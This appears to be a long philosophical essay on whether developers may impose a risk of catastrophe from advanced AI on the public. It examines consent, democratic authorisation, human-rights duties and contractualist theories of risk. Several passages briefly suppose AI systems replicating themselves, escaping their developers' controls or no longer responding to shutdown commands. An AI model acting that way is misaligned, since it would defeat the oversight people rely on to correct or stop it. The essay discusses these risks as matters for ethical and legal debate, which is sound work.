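A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation fails and what happens when it does, but an AI developer has no such figures. Häggström recounts that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström also notes that people kept finding new capabilities in such models for months after release. Anyone who consented on the day of release would therefore have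 relied on an incomplete description.

In medical ethics, however, a volunteer can validly consent to a trial of a new drug whose side effects nobody knows, as long as the researchers are not hiding anything. Manufacturers put nanomaterials into products ranging from sports equipment to shoe polish before toxicologists agree on how dangerous they are. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, likewise conclude that this uncertainty calls for an open discussion of what is unknown but is no reason in principle to abandon consent.

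A developer could hold that discussion too. It could publish its tests, explain what they cannot detect and report how far experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe. It could also describe the worst outcome, since everyone understands what it would mean for all people to die. But the developer cannot give a reliable probability of that outcome or explain how it would happen.

How much an AI company must tell people depends on the standard of disclosure. Courts have applied three standards to doctors, requiring them to disclose what members of the profession customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what the particular patient would want to know, given her own values. The first would suit AI companies because they could set the custom themselves. Under the second, a company whose chief executive put the chance of catastrophe at 25% would have to disclose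 that estimate to anyone whose consent it sought.

### Whether anyone could understand the risk

Some critics think that no amount of disclosure would be enough for valid consent. In a 2022 paper, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can understand how advanced AI works or predict what it will do, and Scientific American reported his conclusion that people cannot hope to control it as it becomes more intelligent. He has also argued that nobody can consent to an uncontrollable AI, because valid consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, and nobody can understand what such an AI would do. On this view, a developer cannot solve the problem by explaining more or asking more people.

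The premise about AI is very strong. As the opening passage of his own paper points out, calling such a problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone has tried or ever will try. Even if he is right about that, his argument also needs a demanding view of understanding, on which a person must grasp the consequences of an act and not just the choice itself. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a much less demanding view, on which someone who consents must know that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is being asked to consent to. Other philosophers think that a patient who knows she has understood a treatment poorly can still validly choose to have it.

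On either of these views, an adult could agree to the release of a system that nobody can predict and that might kill her. She would be accepting a gamble at unknown odds, which people are allowed to do with their own lives. The argument therefore does not prove that consent is impossible. It does mean that a casual yes counts for very little, because a person who thinks the developer has the system under control has misunderstood what she is agreeing to. Even if he were right that nobody can understand enough to say yes, people could still say no, as the confused patient can.

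Even if she consented, her consent would cover only her own exposure. One passenger in the taxi cannot accept the jump on behalf of the other two.

### People who use AI and people who don't

A company might claim that its customers have already agreed to the risks of its product. Spruit and colleagues allow that buying a product containing nanomaterials may count as consenting to its risks, though the quality of that consent depends on how open the producer is and how much room the buyer has to reflect. Someone who uses a chatbot could similarly accept the risk that it gives a wrong answer or stores private information. A person can mostly avoid these risks by no longer using the chatbot.

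A person's risk from a global catastrophe does not depend on whether she subscribes to an AI service, so subscribing can hardly be a choice to run that risk. Her silence is not tacit consent either, because no convention treats opening a chatbot as agreement to a chance of extinction. Many people also use AI because an employer requires it, and Spruit and colleagues point out that reflection cannot make up for a lack of alternatives. People who have never used AI have done nothing that a company could cite as consent.

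Another argument is that people's behaviour elsewhere implies consent. If they accept a one in a million risk for the sake of cheap gas, perhaps they have implicitly accepted any technology that is equally safe. HSE reasoned partly in this way when it defended its lower limit. Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, examines this inference for proposals to cool the planet, such as spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. The inference requires an objective measure on which two technologies carry the same risk, and there is none when the probabilities are unknown. It also assumes that people apply the same values to every kind of risk and do not change their minds, and it leaves experts to say what everyone else has agreed to.

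All three problems arise for AI. Someone who accepts a small chance of dying in a gas explosion expects her children and her country to survive her, so accepting that risk does not mean she accepts an equal chance that everyone dies.

### Children, future people and withdrawal

Parents can consent to medical treatment for their children, but this authority has limits. Research guidelines around the world restrict the risks that researchers may impose on people who cannot consent, even in studies that would greatly benefit others. A parent who welcomed AI development could not simply consent to risking a child's safety for the sake of progress, and one who opposed it would have no way to take the child out of danger.

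Future people cannot be asked for their consent, so, as Wong notes, no project with effects lasting generations could meet a strict requirement of express consent. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks that appeals to the consent of future generations have confused debates about altering their genes, and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. That seems right about consent, but future people's interests can still count, since someone today can poison a well that they will drink from. Extinction is a stranger case because the people whose consent was missing would never exist. Anyone who objects on their behalf needs an argument about the value of their lives.

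The right to withdraw is just as hard to reproduce. One explanation for this right is that people should not be under another person's arbitrary control, even if they once agreed to it. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial stops taking the drug, but a user who deletes an account is still exposed to the system. Members of the public could therefore withdraw only if they could make the company shut the system down. That would require an institution with the power to order a shutdown and a system that still responded to shutdown commands, and the shutdown could still come too late. If a company has published a model so that anyone can copy it, nobody can recall every copy. The proposals Wong discusses raise a similar problem, since nobody can opt out of a change to the atmosphere.

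### Deployment as an experiment on the public

Some critics describe AI deployment as an experiment on people who never volunteered, because developers learn much of what their systems do only after releasing them. The Nuremberg Code, written in 1947 in response to Nazi medical experiments, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Linnet Taylor applies this tradition to AI in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Taylor notes that software companies have long released unfinished products and watched how people use them. Her earlier examples include tests of biometric payment systems in refugee camps, where residents could not easily refuse. She regards generative AI as an extreme case because companies have built it into so many products that people can hardly avoid it.

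Calling something an experiment does not show that it needs everyone's consent, though the comparison is useful. Before car makers introduced airbags widely around 1990, engineers had tested them on dummies representing many kinds of passenger, including infants and pregnant women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk reports that airbags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and that engineers used the accidents to improve them. The public took part in an experiment in that sense too, but few people would say that every motorist should have had a veto.

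Taylor argues more convincingly that AI development lacks the checks that medical research has. Medical researchers usually need an ethics committee's approval before they ask anyone for consent, and the committee can reject a study that willing volunteers would have joined. A similar review of AI systems would not need the consent of eight billion people. It could require developers to test on small groups, stop when something went wrong and prove that they were able to stop.

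### What follows when nobody has consented

Careful drivers do nothing wrong even though pedestrians have not consented to the risk, and the man in McCarthy's example may take his neighbour's drug without asking her. Bolinger's *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* likewise treats consent as only one of many considerations that can make an act permissible.

A developer could say that people *would* agree to the risk if they thought about it properly, but whether they would depends largely on how one imagines them thinking. John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both asked what arrangements people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. Rawls's choosers do not know the probabilities and pick the arrangement in which the worst position is as good as possible. Harsanyi's assume they are equally likely to be anyone and pick the arrangement with the highest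 expected benefit. Harsanyi's choosers might accept a small chance of extinction in return for great wealth, while Rawls's would probably object. Appealing to hypothetical consent cannot settle which group represents the actual public.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent by distinguishing two senses of autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over one's own life, and *non-alienation* is living in a way that fits one's own deepest values. A doctor who works out what an unconscious patient would have wanted can respect the patient's values even though the patient has no say. But a company that could ask members of the public and guesses instead denies them a say for no good reason, and its guess has to cover people with very different values.

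It may be more promising to drop the word "consent" and ask either whether each person could reasonably accept the risk, as contractualists do, or whether a legitimate body has authorised it. Häggström takes the second approach, calling for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue. Wong shows that the two approaches are not interchangeable, because an institution can have the authority to permit a project that is not justified to a person it puts in serious danger. For example, a properly elected government could authorise a factory that treats its neighbours unfairly.

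Consent still matters where people can give it. A company can ask its employees before exposing them to a dangerous experiment, and its customers before testing a new feature on them. A refusal is evidence even when it is not a veto. If most well-informed people rejected the terms on which a developer proposed to endanger them, the developer would have trouble arguing that the terms were fair. If the developer did not ask, or people refused, it could not defend the release by saying that they had agreed to it. But the lack of consent would not by itself prove that the release was wrong, just as it does not prove that driving is wrong.

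## Authorisation by voters and governments

Häggström thinks that even if individuals have no veto, AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population. He adds that even a successful superhuman AI would probably upend the labour market and transform the rest of society, so the public has a claim to decide regardless of the risk of catastrophe. He calls for elections, which would need well-informed voters, and says we currently have neither.

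"Consent" is a slightly misleading word for authorisation by voters, because someone who votes against a project and loses has not agreed to it. An election can give a government *authority*, the standing to settle a question for everybody, including the people who disagree. Authorisation is therefore a different justification from consent, and it must also hold for people who voted against the project.

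### What a vote can provide

Suppose 100 villagers must decide whether to allow a small reactor, and 60 want it and 40 do not. Whatever they decide, some of them will have to live with a decision they oppose. If they vote, they all have an equal say, and nobody has to submit to a neighbour's private judgement. This equal say is the main reason the losers may have to accept the result. A company that releases a dangerous system on its own judgement gives outsiders no such reason. Understanding the risk better than most voters would not give its chief executive the right to decide for them.

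An equal say means little if people don't know what they are voting on. A government that hid the reactor's accident record before an election could not cite its victory as approval of the danger. Voters also need the power to reverse their decision. The 40 can accept losing partly because they can keep arguing, win the next vote and close the reactor. The same power lets the 60 correct a mistake.

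Some people who want AI development to continue reply that collective consent is an impossible standard, because no society ever consented to farming or the industrial revolution. But nobody could decide whether the industrial revolution should happen, since it grew out of countless separate choices. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and the governments of the countries where they operate could license or forbid the next one.

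A legislature can also pass a law but leave the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to others. According to Orwat and colleagues, the European Commission's draft AI Act listed the high-risk uses but would have let most providers of such systems check their own compliance. It also divided the value judgements about acceptable risk among several bodies. A parliament that passes such a law has approved a procedure, but may not have considered how much danger the public should bear.

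### Minorities, foreigners and decisions nobody can reverse

A majority does not have authority over everything, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. If a town voted to play Russian roulette with a sleeping resident, he would have as strong a complaint as if a housemate had done it alone.

Even so, democracies often make decisions that put lives at risk, such as building roads, licensing reactors and sometimes conscripting soldiers. A vote on AI would also differ from the roulette case because the majority would share the danger, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But people might not all have the same amount to gain or lose. A voter with an incurable disease might reasonably gamble on faster medical research, while a healthy child has far more years to lose and no vote. Governments that conscript soldiers usually point to a war as well as to a majority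 in parliament, and a government that authorised a dangerous AI system would likewise need to give the outvoted minority a reason beyond the vote itself.

A national vote also leaves out most of the people exposed. The United States has about 340 million of the world's eight billion people, so even a unanimous American vote would represent only about 4% of them. An American on the losing side can campaign to reverse the result, but a farmer in Malawi cannot. A treaty is the closest available substitute for a world vote. Its authority would depend partly on how many countries ratified it, and would be weaker where the signing governments were not answerable to their own people.

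The last difficulty is that some outcomes are irreversible. Losing voters are promised another chance at the next election, but if an AI system killed everyone, there would be no next election. A defender of the vote can answer that refusing may be irreversible too, at least for a patient who dies waiting for a drug that AI would have discovered. That loss is serious, but after a refusal the electorate can still reconsider. This difference is a reason to require more than a bare majority for the riskier choice, as many constitutions do for amendments, and to hold a new vote before each major step, while voters can still withdraw their approval.

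### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion, in the New Mexico desert. Häggström regards this test, code-named Trinity, as the one striking precedent for risking everything on the planet. Some of the project's physicists had wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, but because so much was at stake, Emil Konopinski and two colleagues looked into it further. They reported that ignition was very unlikely, but admitted that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment, and called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere.

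Häggström dates the report to 1946, the year after the test, so the project's leaders cannot have read its last sentence in that form before they went ahead, though he tells the story as if they had. The sentence is better evidence that the physicists who knew the calculation best still thought it incomplete a year after the test.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled in a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had done some of the early calculations, denied that there had ever been a real chance. If Compton remembered correctly, he was prepared to accept a risk on behalf of about 2.3 billion people, which at his limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

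In a formal sense, an elected government had authorised the test. President Roosevelt had approved the project and Congress had paid for it, although most members did not know what the money was for. But voters could not weigh a danger they had never heard of, and people in other countries had no say. The physicists turned out to be right about the atmosphere, but that did not give them authority to run the risk, just as a man who aims a revolver at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger is not excused because the chamber was empty.

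A defender of the test could say that the government could not publish its doubts during a war without revealing the bomb. This excuse was stronger when Germany might also have been building one, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Trade secrets give AI companies no comparable reason to hide how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### What governments have decided about AI

Some campaigners now explicitly demand public approval. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. A system that scientists considered safe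 but the public did not want would therefore remain banned. The statement does not specify how to measure buy-in or which countries' publics count.

In 2026 the debate turned increasingly to the speed of development. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" addressed it in July, and Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" did so in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Outside evaluators could better inform the public without giving it a vote.

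At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has some connection to voters because an elected president signed it. But it is voluntary, no legislature passed it, and its reported terms concern how companies should supervise themselves, not how much risk they may impose on everyone else. A few days later, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses from the laboratories. The hearing was a small step towards informing the public, but the council has no power over most of the people concerned.

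Legislatures have done more, though seldom about extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that the European AI Act bans some uses outright but does not directly address human extinction, and that in 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have addressed catastrophic harm. California has since passed a narrower transparency law, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. None of these laws specifies an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

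### What surveys can and cannot show

When no vote has been held, opinion surveys are the best evidence of what the public would accept. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The survey also found that 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high.

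In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Of these adults, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose speed.

The Future of Life Institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, from autumn 2025, comes closest to addressing authorisation. In it, 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

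With 2,000 respondents, the sampling error on the 64% is only about two percentage points, so the wording matters more. The figure combines people who would allow superhuman AI under some conditions with people who never would, and few respondents are likely to object to proof of safety. The sponsor also campaigns for a ban. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so some people may have chosen the rules to protect their privacy. None of these questions mentioned a probability of catastrophe, so someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk and someone who would accept none could have given the same answer. All three surveys sampled Americans and predate the AI security incidents of summer 2026.

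The surveys make it hard for a developer to claim that the American public has accepted rapid development with few rules, but they cannot show that anyone has consented. A respondent gives an opinion without taking on any risk or giving anyone permission to impose one. Even if 95% of a sample accepted a risk, they could not accept it for the other 5%, let alone for people outside the sample.

A group of randomly chosen citizens who questioned experts for several months would provide better evidence of what people think once they understand the subject. A sceptic might object that the members would mostly defer to the experts. Unless a legislature had given the group the power to decide, its verdict would only be evidence of what an informed public might want.

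### The duty to protect life

Human rights treaties limit what a government may authorise, however large its majority. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids the arbitrary deprivation of life. *General comment No. 36*, the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of that article, explains that a killing can be lawful under a country's own law and still be arbitrary. A parliament therefore cannot make a danger to life acceptable simply by passing a law that permits it.

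States must also protect people from others. According to the Committee, they must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, including threats from private companies, with reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. A state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. This legal position is close to the ethical one that the sleeper's case suggested, although here the complaint is against a state that failed to prevent the danger.

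The Committee says that a state must also ensure that companies based in its territory act consistently with the right to life when their activities directly and foreseeably affect the lives of people abroad. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018) notes that this arguably goes beyond the usual test, under which a state has duties to people over whom it has power or effective control. On the Committee's reading, the farmer in Malawi has a claim against the American government even though she has no vote in the United States.

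She would have trouble enforcing it. The Committee's comments carry weight but are not binding in themselves. The United States has ratified the Covenant, but it has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory, and it does not allow individuals to bring complaints to the Committee. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. This procedure is therefore largely unavailable against the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

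European judges have more power, and they have developed two tests. In *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights considered a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil and eventually shot the pupil and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have prevented it. According to the extract in the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the authorities breach their duty if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to avoid it. The court found no breach. It was wary of placing an impossible burden on the police, who have limited resources and cannot predict everything people do. The test suits a family threatened by a particular man, but it fits poorly with a possible AI catastrophe,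 which would have no identified target and might be years away.

The European Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of activities that are dangerous by nature. Its *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in April 1993. According to the court's factsheet *Environment and the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022), the refuse engulfed more than ten houses beside the tip. The explosion killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger almost two years earlier, but the authorities had done nothing effective about it. The court found a breach of the right to life, even though the residents had built their homes without permission. States must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of such activities, even if they do not know in advance who the victims will be.

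A powerful AI system is more like the tip than the teacher. But engineers knew how methane explodes and what would have prevented the explosion, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is possible at all. The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar difficulty about distant harm from climate change in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual women brought the case because of the danger from heatwaves. The court ruled that Switzerland had breached the association's right to respect for private and family life by doing too little about climate change, but it did not decide the claim about the right to life.

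The judges did discuss how that claim would work. According to the Cambridge International Law Journal's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, they would still require a "real and imminent" risk to life, but would interpret the phrase in light of the grave risk that climate harm becomes inevitable and irreversible. The same interpretation would help someone bringing a case about AI, because by the time a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it.

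Such a case would still face a procedural obstacle. The court heard only the association's claim, and rejected the four women's individual claims because they did not meet its especially demanding criteria for being victims. It does not let people sue on behalf of the public. If a risk threatens everyone equally, no one can easily show that it affects her more than others, so an individual may find it harder to challenge a risk to all humanity than a local one.

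### Whether states must regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of human extinction from AI. They begin with the *precautionary principle*, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development made famous. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. States have applied it to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology as well as the environment, and Druzin and colleagues infer that it covers AI too.

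Druzin and colleagues then connect it to the right to life. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has told states to take precautions when environmental damage might threaten life, even without scientific certainty. In a case brought by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, the Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must keep assessing the risks of AI and put laws and supervision in place, whether a public body or a private company is building the system.

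Extending the precautionary principle from the environment to AI is open to dispute. As Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, a World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the principle as general law, and at least one scholar confines it to the environment. The Human Rights Committee mentioned the precautionary approach only when discussing environmental harm. In the Torres Strait case, it found breaches of other rights but not of the right to life.

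Even if the argument succeeds, it binds states but not companies, which have no direct obligations under human rights law. Druzin and colleagues also do not specify what form regulation should take. They would like to require developers to prove their products safe before selling them, but concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

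It is also unclear how much evidence triggers the duty. Druzin and colleagues emphasise that experts generally agree the risk is above zero, but Häggström points out that the risk of starting a world war by crossing a street is also above zero. If any risk above zero triggered the duty, states would face their own problem of paralysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle on these grounds, since regulation and inaction both carry risks. A better test comes from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, whose seabed chamber required precautions where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". Failed safety tests and systems that escape their developers' controls are such indications, and they would support a duty to investigate and supervise AI development, though not necessarily to stop it.

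None of these legal tests contains a probability figure. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes an English judge, Lord Phillips, who called trying to find a phrase for the level of risk that engages the right to life "a search for a chimera". He thought only that the risk described in *Osman* was very high. Because the tests are vague, judges can consider what the authorities knew and what precautions they could have taken, but a developer cannot tell whether a one in a million chance of catastrophe is low enough.

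However, judges can fault a government for failing to set its own limits. *Switzerland condemned by the ECHR* reports that the court in the Swiss climate case criticised the country for having no carbon budget and no national limits on greenhouse gas emissions. A court might similarly require a state to decide how much risk AI companies may impose, but leave the figure to its legislature.

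## Justifying a risk to each person exposed to it

A government that has won a vote may still owe a reason to the people it endangers, including those who voted against it. *Contractualism* is a moral theory built on that idea. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out its best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. People don't need to have actually agreed to the principles, so under contractualism a risk can be justified to those who never consented to it. A risk that a majority supported can also be wrong, if somebody in the minority had good enough grounds to object.

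### Comparing objections one at a time

Two rules govern these objections. A person may object to a principle only because of what it would do to someone in her position, so she cannot add her neighbours' losses to hers. Her objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the rules with a choice between killing one man and letting ten million people feel slight discomfort. Each of the ten million has a trivial objection to sparing him, and because contractualists never add objections together, none outweighs his objection to dying.

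For the same reason, no audience could be large enough to justify playing Russian roulette on the sleeper. McCarthy could reach this conclusion only by adding another condition.

In Endörfer's example the man's death is certain, but most harms are not. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, challenges contractualists over ordinary activities that impose some risk on others, such as building a bridge. Contractualists disagree about how strong an objection is when nobody yet knows who will be harmed. An *ex ante complaint* depends on a person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a 1% chance of death gives her a complaint one hundredth as strong as certain death would. An *ex post complaint* depends on the harm a person suffers in an outcome, and is not discounted for that outcome's improbability. Because the decision comes before the harm, ex post contractualists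 ask what objection the eventual victim, whoever that is, could make to the decision.

### Three vaccines for a million children

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, combines two versions of the example into a choice between three vaccines:

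- The *paralysing vaccine* saves every child but leaves each of them with one leg permanently paralysed.
- The *risky vaccine* gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
- The *selective vaccine* saves 999,000 children unharmed but cannot work for the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified from their genes.

The risky and selective vaccines both lead to 1,000 expected deaths. With the risky vaccine, the number could in principle be zero, but the chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

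For illustration, Rüger rates a life in full health at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. A child's prospects with the risky vaccine are then

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99,

compared with 8 for the paralysing vaccine. On the ex ante view, every child has a complaint against the paralysing vaccine and none has a complaint against replacing it with the risky one. The selective vaccine comes last, because it gives 1,000 known children no chance at all.

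On the ex post view, the paralysing vaccine is best. A child killed by the risky vaccine would otherwise have lived with a paralysed leg, and so loses 8, while no child loses more than 2 with the paralysing vaccine. The same comparison rules out the selective vaccine. Rüger thinks an ex post contractualist would probably be indifferent between the risky and selective vaccines, since with either one, somebody dies who could have lived.

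Many people would choose the risky vaccine. Suikkanen (2019) notes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that we accept immunisation against serious non-fatal diseases even when it has a known chance of killing some children. Frick supports this choice by arguing that anyone acting only for the sake of a single child, Clara, would give her the risky vaccine. The other children are in the same position, so the risky vaccine is the best choice for each of them too, and the doctors could honestly tell every family this afterwards. An ex post contractualist has to explain why a choice that was right for Clara becomes wrong when doctors make it a million times.

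### Whether it matters who the victims are

Frick distinguishes between knowing that someone will die and knowing who will die. The victims are *statistical* in the first case and *identified* in the second. Many people give more weight to identified victims, but it is unclear whether they should.

In Rüger's variant of the selective vaccine case, doctors have tested all the children and found 1,000 whom the vaccine cannot save, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of who they are. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine. If a technician recovered the file, the view would forbid it, even though the vaccine, the children and the number of deaths would be the same.

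His other example involves a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Unless someone chooses between two shootings, he will kill all of them. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside, or at the 25 boxes of heavy glass, whose splinters will disfigure their occupants and lower their lives from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that he should shoot at the other 25. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage's prospects are

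25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if he shoots at the ordinary box, and

(25 × 9.5 + 10)/26 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

On the ex ante view, he should now kill Zeta. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make that difference.

Frick does not let people justify a risk by ignorance they could have avoided. He defends giving a vaccine without first identifying which children will die if the test would be very expensive, because no one must spend more than a reasonable amount on finding out. But this defence does not help with the opaque boxes, where nobody has been careless and there is nothing more to find out.

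Suikkanen describes a similar case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one mine, which will seriously injure exactly one of them. You can remove it, but doing so will give you pneumonia. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, so each labourer's ex ante complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, and on the ex ante view you may leave the mine in place. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, defends the ex ante view and suggests treating this as an easy rescue, in which each labourer's substantial danger defeats your appeal to a mild illness. That verdict seems right, but it is hard to reach while also discounting each labourer's injury by its 1% probability.

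Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for another reason. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, since each person would probably gain from the research and avoid selection. Forcing the experiments on those selected would still be wrong. James replies that a person's interest in controlling her own body can count against such a rule whatever the probability of harm. This is plausible, and it means that improving everyone's prospects is not always enough to justify a rule.

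Fried thinks the ex ante view also gives up what made contractualism distinctive. If risks and benefits are spread evenly, the policy with the best prospects for each person will usually be the one with the greatest total benefit. James accepts some adding up of benefits in public policy, but the ex ante view still departs from this approach when a risk is concentrated on a few people, as with the selective vaccine. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view explains many of our judgements about when to help those most at risk instead of the greater number, but doubts that it can match all of them.

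### What the ex post view would forbid

The ex post view avoids these problems, but it seems to forbid much of modern life. Elizabeth Ashford's example is air travel, which occasionally drops debris on people under the flight paths. Endörfer supposes that each of ten million people has a one in a million chance of being severely injured this way over a lifetime. On average, ten people would be hit, and the chance that nobody is hit is only about 1 in 22,000. One of the victims is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm while working in his field. His objection to losing an arm is much stronger than any passenger's objection to staying on the ground, so on the ex post view nobody should fly.

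Fried argues that the same reasoning would let someone reject almost every useful principle. Building a bridge that eases traffic for a whole city may kill a worker, and no commuter loses as much from a traffic jam as that worker loses by dying. This is the same problem of paralysis, but it comes from the strength of one person's objection rather than from a right against every risk.

Scanlon tried to avoid this problem by requiring only reasonable precautions. James objects that if a death is not discounted by its probability, the burden of further precautions can hardly outweigh it. Scanlon has since adopted the ex ante view, and credits an early version of Frick's paper for the change.

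The ex ante view permits aviation, perhaps too easily. Jeb's one-in-a-million chance of injury is a smaller burden than a general ban on flying would be for someone who wants to fly. But Jeb gets nothing from aviation, and Hansson would accept exposing Jeb to its risk only as part of a wider fair exchange.

### Attempts to repair the two views

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but lets people object to the risks they live under as well as to the harms they suffer. People whom a principle endangered but never hurt could then object to it. This makes the ex post view more sensitive to risk, but only if living under a risk is a burden in itself, which many philosophers deny. The burden would also have to be very large to be comparable to somebody's death.

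Other ex post contractualists, among whom Suikkanen counts Michael Otsuka and Sune Holm, stay closer to Scanlon's original version. They could reply that Clara would have a complaint if the risky vaccine killed her. Even if a guardian who did not know the outcome decided sensibly, the act that killed Clara may not have been justifiable to her. This reply weakens Frick's argument from the single child, but it does not help someone decide now whether planes may fly, because that decision has to rest on what people can know beforehand.

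In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) revises the ex ante view instead. His examples, adapted from Otsuka, concern a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. To stop it, the government must release a different hazard over either Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or California, where exactly one of forty million people will die. In one version, the victim will be a Californian with a rare genetic predisposition, though nobody knows who has it. In another, a giant roulette wheel will determine the victim at random.

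An ordinary ex ante contractualist assigns each Californian a one in forty million chance of death in both versions. Steuwer thinks the versions differ. In one, a person with the predisposition already exists and would certainly die if the hazard were released over California, so that person's complaint counts at full strength. In the version with the wheel, nobody is in that position before the spin, so Steuwer permits the release over California.

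This answers Rüger, because the children in the lost file are doomed whether or not anyone can name them, and so is Zeta in her opaque box. But the answer depends on objective chance, and therefore on whether the world is deterministic. If it is, the wheel's victim and Jeb were doomed too, and Steuwer's view might forbid nearly as much as the ex post view. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and thinks it unwise to base a moral theory on them.

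Steuwer also raises a problem for ex post contractualists who count a death at full strength only when somebody is certain to die. In a third version, each of forty million guns has an independent one in forty million chance of killing the Californian it points at. The chance that at least one person dies is about 63%. It would be odd to treat this case very differently from the wheel, since even the wheel might jam and kill nobody. Steuwer concludes that an ex post contractualist should discount the eventual victim's complaint by the 37% chance that there is no victim.

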